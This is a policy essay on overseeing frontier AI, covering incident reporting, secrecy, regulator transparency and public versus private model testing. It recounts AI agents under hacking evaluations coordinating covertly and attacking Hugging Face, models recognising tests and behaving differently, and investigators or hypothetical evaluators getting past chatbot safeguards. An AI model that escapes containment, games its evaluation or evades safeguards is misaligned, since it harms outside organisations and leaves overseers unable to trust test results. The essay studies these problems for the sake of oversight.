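Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online, was hacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that AI agents it had been testing on hacking tasks had probably carried out the attack. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published reports.

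METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) included details that a company might have preferred to leave out. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The public first learned of the break-in from the victim, within three days of its end and before OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack. A detailed account was available after about six weeks.

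The Australian government had to wait much longer, receiving a report only months after an incident involving access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Such a delay matters for practical as well as democratic reasons, because officials who do not know about an intrusion cannot check what the intruder saw, close the gap or warn patients.

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would reliably prevent a repeat. Under SB 53, the Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a critical safety incident, because loss of control has to cause death or injury. It could otherwise have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater danger of catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control doesn't have to cause death or injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack by 23 July, three days after it identified its agents. But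 the report would have gone to the Under Secretary in confidence, and the detailed public account would still have depended on OpenAI's willingness to let outsiders investigate and publish.

Both laws also require developers to report incidents to their regulator rather than to the owner of the system that a model entered. To learn of an incident, a foreign health ministry would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data breaches, or on a regulator in Sacramento or Washington to tell it. A duty to notify the affected organisation directly would be a small addition and would have helped more in the Medicare case than another public report.

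Deadlines are also weak because they start only when the developer realises what has happened. OpenAI's engineers first noticed the unauthorised agent traffic in May but learned what it meant only from an audit in July, so a 72-hour limit would have made no difference between those months.

### When a model can recognise a test

Disclosure has a deeper problem if the information is unreliable. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that outsiders can fail to understand an AI system for six reasons, and that publishing more information addresses only some of them.

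| Why outsiders cannot judge the system | Rost's example | Does disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps it secret for commercial reasons | Software that predicts reoffending for American courts | Yes |
| There is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices approved in the US | Partly |
| Standards bodies turn broad legal principles into technical rules | The EU AI Act | Partly |
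| There is nothing physical to count | Nuclear inspections as a model for AI | No |
| The system detects the test and changes its behaviour | Models that the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates | No |
| The company sets the standard, runs the test and judges the result | AI developers' voluntary commitments | No |

The sentencing software is a fairly simple statistical tool that anybody with the right training could check if the owner had to hand it over. Frontier models are harder to check because they can often detect when they are being tested. Rost cites research in which they did so with close to 80% accuracy. A published test result may therefore describe how a model behaves when it detects a test. Even an evaluator with the model's weights and training records might not know how it will behave after release. Publishing the tests in detail could make this problem worse, because developers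 train new models on text from the internet, which would include the descriptions of the tests.

Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis for others to test. One person rated all six cases. The arrangements for the most capable systems also had the weakest rules, so the comparison cannot show whether disclosure failed because the models were so capable or because nobody had the power to enforce anything.

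When Anthropic revised its voluntary safety policy in May 2025, critics thought it had weakened several promises, and Rost notes that no outside body could demand an explanation or impose a penalty. SB 53 partly changes that. Anthropic can still weaken its framework, but it now has to publish its reasons. It also still assesses its own work, but the attorney general can sue if it says it is following a framework that it has abandoned.

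Publication also lets outsiders check things that do not depend on the model's good behaviour, such as whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, whether it finished them before the release, and whether independent testers had enough time and access. A good report would also state how often the model seemed to recognise a test, so that readers could decide how much to trust the results. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. This was close to the behaviour that worries Rost, and the public learned about it because investigators had access to the agents' records and published what they found.

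This reply supports disclosure more as a check on companies than as a check on models. A developer could run every test it had promised, describe them all honestly and still release a model that had behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Regulators should probably give more weight to evidence from a model's ordinary use, including incidents, than to a clean set of test scores. Yet both laws require developers to publish assessments before release but keep incident reports confidential, so the public can't see some of the evidence that probably matters more.

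### Opening the regulator's own meetings

Requiring a regulator to publish its discussions may also change what people say in them. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff had long taped meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that typed transcripts had survived. The committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

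Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used this accident to study how publicity affects debate. They used software to sort members' words into topics in the transcripts from Greenspan's years as chairman, 1987 to 2006. They compared newer members with more experienced ones, because the economy also changed after 1993 and could have skewed a simple comparison of meetings before and after that year. They expected newcomers, who still had reputations to make, to care more about who might read their words.

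When the committee discussed the state of the economy, the newcomers began to cover more topics and refer to more data, which suggests that they had prepared better. But when it discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and sounded more like Greenspan. Hansen and his colleagues also measured whose topics other members later took up, and found that the newcomers had become more influential. They concluded that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. This is reassuring, though a topic can spread through a committee without leading to a better decision on interest rates. An earlier study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew about the transcripts.

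An AI regulator should worry about conformity among its officials at least as much as a central bank does. Suppose six officials are deciding whether to restrict a model, and the most junior has run the tests and doubts the developer's explanation. If she expects the developer, her future employers and a congressional committee to read her exact words next month, she may keep her doubts to herself. She might also check her figures more carefully before she speaks, which would be a benefit.

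The Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its meetings after three weeks, without attaching names to most of the views in them, and full transcripts after about five years. A frontier AI regulator could likewise publish its decision and reasons quickly, including the arguments of anyone who disagreed, and release the transcript later. Some details would have to stay secret for longer for security reasons. After five years, most of the models discussed would be obsolete. A shorter delay would make the transcripts more useful to Congress and the public, but it would make officials more guarded in meetings.

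## What may stay secret, and who checks decisions made on secret evidence?

A frontier AI regulator will hold material far more sensitive than the transcripts of its meetings. It may know how to get past a model's safeguards, how a developer guards its weights, and which of its own decisions turned out badly. Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret, but the people who choose what to withhold may be the ones publication would embarrass.

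### Which secrets protect anybody?

The safety argument for secrecy is clearest for details of dangerous capabilities, such as the instructions a model gave when testers asked for help with a biological weapon. It is also strong for security weaknesses, which could help a thief steal a model's weights. These weaknesses usually stop being dangerous once the developer fixes them, but weapon instructions may stay dangerous for decades.

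Keeping trade secrets confidential protects a company's investment more than the public's safety, but a developer that expects leaks to its rivals will tell the regulator less. Unfinished deliberations need to stay confidential for a while so that officials can disagree freely. There is no safety reason to keep embarrassing findings secret, such as a regulator's failure to notice a flaw that somebody else found.

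One document can contain all of these. A report on a flaw that the regulator missed has to describe the flaw, so an official could withhold the whole report and truthfully cite security. Deciding sentence by sentence what to withhold takes longer, but it makes it much harder to withhold everything on those grounds.

The US government has recently withheld whole categories of information. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed claims that the administration had told CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). Some capability reports may well contain dangerous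 details, but a report can usually describe what a model can do without explaining how to get it to do so.

Most of the government's framework for testing frontier models is also secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal documents, and obtained 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents at the end of October, despite an agreement in September.

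Officials can reasonably keep the test questions secret, because developers might train their models to pass. It's harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing who conducts a review, how long it takes or how a developer can appeal. Hiding these details may also favour large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan reports that large companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

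### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank supervisors keep nearly all their findings about individual banks secret. An examiner who reveals a finding can go to prison, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports. The Federal Reserve claims to own this "confidential supervisory information", so a bank may not publish even a favourable report about itself, according to Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*.

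Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and once had more than $200 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, along with more than two dozen previously confidential documents. The bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

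Supervisors had marked 12 of those 31 as needing immediate attention. Six from November 2021 were about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back. In May 2022 supervisors added three about the bank's board, risk management and internal audit, and in August they rated its governance deficient. That rating normally leads to an enforcement agreement, but the agreement was still a draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later.

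Supervisors had considered the lower rating in autumn 2021 but decided they lacked the evidence, partly because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, later suggested publishing any finding that a bank had not resolved within 60 days, according to *US bank supervision needs more speed, transparency in wake of SVB debacle*. His rule would have made the six liquidity findings public at the start of January 2022, more than fourteen months before the bank failed. By the day it failed, 30 of the 31 findings would have been public. Investors and large depositors could have demanded repairs, and supervisors would have had to explain why they were waiting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine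 on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) argues that outsiders now cannot assess how well supervisors do their job until a bank fails.

Supervisors reply that publication could start a bank run. Silicon Valley Bank relied heavily on deposits above the insured limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 alone, and a public warning might have started the run earlier.

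This danger would have grown during 2022. In January the Federal Reserve had not yet begun to raise interest rates, and the bank would probably have had time to raise money and repair its controls. By December clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion in a year and the bank's bonds had lost much of their value, so a warning could easily have caused a run. Requiring early, automatic publication of findings is therefore safer than letting officials choose when to publish, because they will probably wait until the news is frightening.

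Publishing the supervisors' ratings alone would have helped much less. Supervisors rated the bank's liquidity "strong" until 2021 and still called it "satisfactory" in August 2022, so the ratings would have reassured depositors who should have been worried. Publishing every finding in full might have helped hackers, because at least a dozen of the 31 concerned computer systems and data security.

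The Federal Reserve publishes totals of unresolved findings. The 18 large banks just below the very biggest had 221 in June 2023, up from 157 a year earlier, according to Financial Advisor's *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks*. Customers cannot tell from these totals how many findings their own bank had.

The fear of a run is a weaker argument for secrecy about AI than about banks, because a sound bank can fail if people think it will, but a safe model doesn't become dangerous because people fear it. Publishing a description of how to defeat a model's safeguards does make it more dangerous. An AI regulator could keep the method of attack secret and still publish the number of serious findings against each developer, their general subject and how long each had been open.

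### How secrecy spreads

A short list of secrets can grow quickly. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced an atomic energy bill that would have restricted some technical information but not basic science. His committee found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying early in 1946 made its members more cautious. According to a 1980 U.S. House report, the final Atomic Energy Act restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power.

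Information on these subjects was secret from the moment it existed, even if no official had decided it was dangerous. People later called this rule "born classified". Officials could only choose what to release. They inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents and took more than a year to release a substantial amount.

The rule even covered ideas that private citizens had on their own. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that a scientist could, in theory, make a discovery and then have no right to keep the notes. In 1950, at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium after a similar request.

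Secrecy can also reveal information. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb.

An AI law that restricted all information about dangerous capabilities could easily cover accident reports and university research on how models recognise that they are being tested. A safer law would let officials restrict a piece of information only if they identified the harm that releasing it could cause.

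In 1980, Congress set a standard for when officials could keep security arrangements at nuclear plants secret. An early draft let them withhold details if disclosure "could have" a significant harmful effect, but legislators worried that officials would not need to show even a slight probability of harm. They also rejected "is likely to", because it would have required better than even odds. They settled on "could reasonably be expected to", which requires some evidence but not proof that an attack is probable.

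### Tiered disclosure

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes dividing an evaluator's results into three levels: unclassified ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of capabilities. Vinh Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Their proposal is for an industry-funded standards body, but a government regulator could use the same levels. They want the levels defined before the first classified finding appears, because "national-security designations expand when left undefined".

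Suppose evaluators try 200 times to get an unreleased model to help them sabotage a water-treatment plant. The model refuses 188 times. The other 12 attempts succeed, all by disguising the request in the same way. In one of them, the model also finds a previously unknown flaw in a control device that thousands of plants use.

| Level | Who reads it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Public rating | Anybody | The model's hacking ability is high and its safeguards are inadequate. One serious finding has been open for 20 days. |
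| Confidential finding | The developer and the evaluators | The 12 successful conversations, the disguise and the deadline for a repair |
| Classified detail | Officials and evaluators with security clearances | The flaw in the device, and any intelligence on foreign groups that could exploit it |

The success rate of 12 in 200, or 6%, is hard to assign to one level. It might encourage an attacker to keep trying, but it doesn't reveal the disguise. Under the 1980 test, an official would struggle to show that the figure alone could reasonably be expected to cause harm, so it probably belongs in the public rating. Without it, readers could not tell a model that failed once from one that failed half the time.

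The company that makes the control device needs to know about the flaw most urgently, but none of the three levels includes it. As in the Medicare case, the law would need to provide for warning companies directly, even if their staff have no security clearances.

Suppose too that the regulator tested an earlier version of the model in the spring and missed the disguise. A rating describes the model, so this mistake would not appear at the public level unless the regulator also had to publish its own errors. The regulator could also publish the disguise once the developer had repaired the safeguards and a second round of tests had confirmed the repair. It might have to wait longer if the same disguise worked on other companies' models.

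### Who can check a closed decision?

Even with a public rating, readers must trust people who have seen the rest of the evidence. Several bodies can examine that evidence on the public's behalf, but each has a serious weakness.

| Body | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared legislative committee | Question officials in private, then change the law or the budget | Members cannot tell voters what they have learned |
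| Inspector general | Demand the agency's records and publish conclusions | Often starts after something has gone wrong |
| Court | Read secret evidence and overturn a decision | Acts only if somebody sues, and often defers to officials on security |
| Audit office | Investigate an agency or run its own tests | Can recommend changes but not order them |
| Expert panel | Judge the technical reasoning and whether a secret needs to be secret | Usually only advises, and many experts have ties to developers |

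A committee can question a secret decision only if it knows the decision was made. In 1951 Congress allowed the president to share some nuclear information with other countries, but required him to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fully informed. An AI law could similarly require the regulator to tell a security-cleared committee about every emergency order within a few days, and about every serious case in which the regulator decided not to issue one.

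Inspectors general are independent investigators inside government agencies. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, concluded that supervision had not changed as the bank became riskier. It came out in September, six months after the bank failed. If an inspector general examined a random sample of an AI regulator's closed files every year, they might notice such a pattern while officials could still act on it.

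Courts can force officials to defend a secret, but the process is slow and expensive. In March 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after much the same information appeared elsewhere. A settlement in September 1980 released about 95% of the documents the court had kept secret. Some had presumably become harmless by then, but the figure suggests officials had claimed far more secrecy than they needed. The defendants had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

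The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has shown how to publish a conclusion without revealing the method. In the spring of 2026 its investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past each one's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. The GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. It withheld the prompts and did not say which platform produced which result. It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few tests to compare the companies.

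An expert panel could help all of these bodies, because judges and legislators may not know whether a supposedly dangerous fact is already in textbooks. Scientists filled this role informally in the 1940s. In 1948 their pressure led the Atomic Energy Commission to lift its restrictions on mathematics, instruments and any physical or biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. A panel for frontier AI could have the power to refer disputed redactions to a judge, which would partly make up for the fact that outsiders cannot challenge them under the FRONTIER Act. The panel would need members from universities, from other governments' institutes and from among people who had worked for developers.

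### Release dates and whistleblowers

Information tends to stay secret when nobody has to decide whether to keep it that way. Some American bank examination records are still closed after more than a hundred years, and officials have deliberately destroyed others. Brookings suggests preserving all of them and publishing them after a fixed delay, ideally years rather than decades. An AI regulator could set a release date for each kind of secret and require an official to give a public reason for every extension. Weapon instructions might stay closed indefinitely, while most trade secrets would probably lose their value within a few years.

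Release dates for secret information don't help if officials or a company hide a problem that is still dangerous. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that employees of frontier developers should be able to report risks to suitable government offices without fear of retaliation. California's SB 53 already protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

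These protections would not help an evaluator inside the regulator who thinks her managers have softened a classified finding. She cannot safely go to a journalist, and reporting it to her managers would be pointless, so she would need a legal right to take the evidence to an inspector general or a cleared committee. Private evaluators would need the same right, because they often see models under non-disclosure agreements that a company could use to threaten them.

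### The regulator as a target for spies

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A thief who broke into it might get the known weaknesses of every frontier model at once, while breaking into a developer would yield only that company's secrets.

The regulator could reduce the danger by testing models on the developers' own computers and never holding the weights. It could also store each company's findings separately and delete working copies after a test, while keeping the official record for later reviewers. The wartime atomic bomb project went further and allowed people to know only what their jobs required. Soviet spies still infiltrated the project, and Quist found that the rule had seriously delayed the work at least once.

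Strict separation would also make some dangers harder to notice. If one team tests OpenAI's models, another tests Anthropic's and neither may read the other's results, neither team would learn that the same way of disguising a harmful request works on both companies' models. At least a few people would need to see everything, and foreign spies would most want to recruit those people.

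## Should government test the models itself or license private bodies to do it?

A regulator that leaves model testing to others holds fewer secrets worth stealing, but it has to trust the testers. OpenAI wants government scientists to examine the most capable models before release. The FRONTIER Act would license private companies to assess the largest developers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a single testing body that the industry pays for and a public agency oversees.

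### Government testing

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes that Congress first make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. CAISI's evaluations would become compulsory only once it had enough skilled staff.

A developer would then have to submit its most capable models to CAISI before releasing them to the public. CAISI would test what each model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and would recommend changes. It could not block the release, but the developer would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they had changed enough.

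CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from endless delays, but Congress would in effect cancel some of the tests if it cut CAISI's budget.

The best argument for government testing is that officials know things that private testers don't. OpenAI points to classified intelligence and to expertise in defending against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A private tester might not be able to tell whether a model's detailed answer about a weapon would work.

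### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes instead that the government license several private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of one. The regulator would write detailed requirements, check that the developer met them and collect fines if it did not. A dissatisfied developer could switch to another regulator.

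Letting developers choose their regulator could lead them to pick the most lenient one. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, argues that private regulators would not compete on quality, because each would lose its licence unless it achieved outcomes set by the government. They would compete to achieve those outcomes more cheaply or with less trouble for the developer.

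Judging licensed private regulators by their results works well where the government can count the outcomes. For example, it could license private regulators of self-driving cars and compare injuries per million miles among each regulator's clients. This comparison would not work for AI catastrophes, because the clients of a lax regulator and those of a strict one would probably both go years without causing one.

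In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system that rewards developers for joining. A private body would certify developers that met its standards and audit them every year. In return, people harmed by somebody else's misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares this to the position of telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because a criminal used the phone.

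Ball proposes a defence against lax private regulators. If the government revoked a private body's licence, every developer that the body had certified would lose its legal protection, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a regulator known for being easy on its clients. But the government might hesitate to use this power, since it would expose several companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the government to save it for serious misconduct.

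Under this arrangement, people harmed by a certified model would lose a right to compensation. Ball suggests lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. In its blueprint, OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility", even though it would be one of the main beneficiaries.

### An industry-funded body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that makes and enforces rules for American brokers. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

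The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

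Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios that he hoped to have his proposed U.S.-led AI watchdog running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised the idea (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something closer to the FAA, a federal agency that could block a release from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

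A weakness of the comparison with FINRA is that the AI body would have far fewer members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can displease any one of them without much risk. If five developers funded the AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget, and the body would have to take seriously any developer's threat to leave during the voluntary stage. FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They also expect allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

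| Plan | Who tests | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Can the tester stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with certified private assessors for periodic reviews | The law, for CAISI's evaluations | Taxpayers, for CAISI's evaluations | No |
| *Regulatory Markets* | Licensed private regulators | The developer | The developer | It can impose requirements and fines |
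| Ball's private governance | Licensed private bodies | The developer, if it joins | The developer | No, but it can remove legal protection |
| Hassabis's standards body | One body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The law, once testing is compulsory | Mostly the industry | Not at first, but later a model would have to pass |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | The developer | The developer | No, but it must report imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary |

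### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives borrows most from *Regulatory Markets*. The bill would let each very large developer hire any licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) with room for another client.

The IVO would assess the model and the developer's safety framework, its management, and how it monitored and dealt with risks, including those from models used only inside the company. It would judge whether these met the bill's test that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, but could impose reasonable security rules. The IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report.

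The IVO would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a gentler version before the government saw the original. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. If the IVO later learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to report this within a week. It would have to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

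To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest, and IVOs would have to report where their money came from. The bill is stricter about the ordinary auditors who check whether developers follow their own frameworks. It bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The section on IVOs contains no such ban. The Under Secretary could add one by regulation, but it's odd that Congress would write the ban into the bill only for auditors, who have the easier job.

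The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO submitted a misleading plan, failed to follow its plan in an important way, lost its independence or kept using obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but the penalty depends on the Under Secretary finding out that a model was inadequate, which might never happen without a disaster or a second set of tests.

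People injured in a catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO, because they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that had caused death or serious injury. Some protection makes sense, since few companies would want to assess frontier models if one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But this protection removes most of the pressure that lawsuits could put on a careless assessor, so the regulator would have to rely almost entirely on licensing to keep assessors careful.

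Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. Under the July text, a developer that received a bad report would have to explain its plans, and the Under Secretary's future rules might require repairs. The bill itself would let the government stop the work only when a catastrophe is imminent.

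### California's voluntary version

California's governor signed two laws on outside assessment of AI on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of IVOs under the state's Government Operations Agency, starting in January 2027. The agency will set requirements for the IVOs' expertise, methods and independence and convene working groups to identify safety standards, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

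SB 813 deals mainly with who is qualified to assess AI systems, while AB 1405 lets customers and officials see who audits them and holds those auditors to common standards of conduct. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described an early version of AB 1405 as covering AI audits under any state law, so the bill may apply far beyond frontier models. For example, it could help a hospital check the auditor of a diagnostic tool.

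SB 813 became milder in the legislature. An earlier version, which the California Assembly analysed, would have created a special commission to write two levels of standards, one for obeying the law and a higher one for best practice. The final act gives the work to an existing agency. Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill, so the same group has promoted both the Californian and the federal plans. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

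A voluntary system depends on developers wanting to be assessed. Large customers or insurers might insist on an assessment, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to request one. The FRONTIER Act's compulsory system might displace parts of California's system, since King says the bill would override new state rules on auditing and verification.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new flight-control system, MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for about 18 months and published its final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020.

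For the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and paid the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, known as authorised representatives. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The House committee found that Boeing knew several things the FAA did not. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the authorised representatives knew about this test, but neither they nor anyone else at Boeing told the FAA.

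In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Three years later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds.

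Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

The FAA's own managers were also a problem. They sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists in a separate dispute over protecting the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair, yet the aircraft kept flying until after the second. Better information would have helped the FAA only if its managers had been willing to act on it.

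The FRONTIER Act would avoid the worst part of this arrangement, because an IVO's assessors could not be the developer's own employees. They would also report directly to the government. But the bill gives them access to the developer's records only on request, and they might not know to ask for a result like the 10-second test. Requiring the developer to volunteer any result that contradicts its safety claims would fill this gap. After the crashes, Congress created a similar duty for aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' representatives individually.

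### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

Independent companies can also give their clients the results they want. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for these ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies issuing the bonds. This worked tolerably for decades because thousands of companies issued ordinary bonds, and an agency could afford to lose one as a client.

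Mortgage securities gave banks more power over the rating agencies. Banks combined thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments, and they needed the top rating, AAA, to sell most of each deal. The Securities and Exchange Commission examined a sample of subprime deals in 2008 and found that 12 banks had arranged 80% of them. It also found that an agency usually received its full fee only if it issued the rating. A bank could therefore ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire whichever was most generous.

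In 2004 a Standard & Poor's employee complained in an email that the agency had just lost a large deal to Moody's because Moody's demanded a much smaller cushion against losses. A Senate investigation published the email in 2011. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those securities.

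Payment by the issuer explains only part of this. The agencies assumed in their models that house prices would not fall nationwide at once, and many investors who had not paid for any rating made the same mistake. But the commission also blamed the agencies' pursuit of market share and pressure from the banks, and a company that earns more by being optimistic has less reason to question an optimistic model.

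An IVO would depend more on each client than a rating agency does. Only a handful of developers would be very large, so an IVO might have just one or two clients. If its only client left, it might have to close.

### What private testers might do better

Private organisations can usually hire faster and pay more than government departments. King expects engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and former staff of government AI institutes to set up IVOs. IVOs could also specialise. The bill lets them subcontract parts of an assessment, so an IVO could hire a biosecurity laboratory for one set of tests and a hacking team for another.

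But the independence rules will exclude some of these people, because many of the best engineers own shares in the companies they would be judging. Ball suggests making them sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private regulators, and limiting how many former developers each regulator could employ. Each of these rules would make the assessor more trustworthy but would also make it harder to find staff.

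Probably the most interesting argument for private testing is that it lets different methods compete. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. If CAISI did all the testing and its method missed a certain kind of danger, that danger could go unnoticed in every model. Several assessors using different methods might find more, and the government could require all of them to adopt whatever worked.

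King also thinks reputation will keep assessors honest, because no developer wants one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers might also avoid an assessor known for finding problems.

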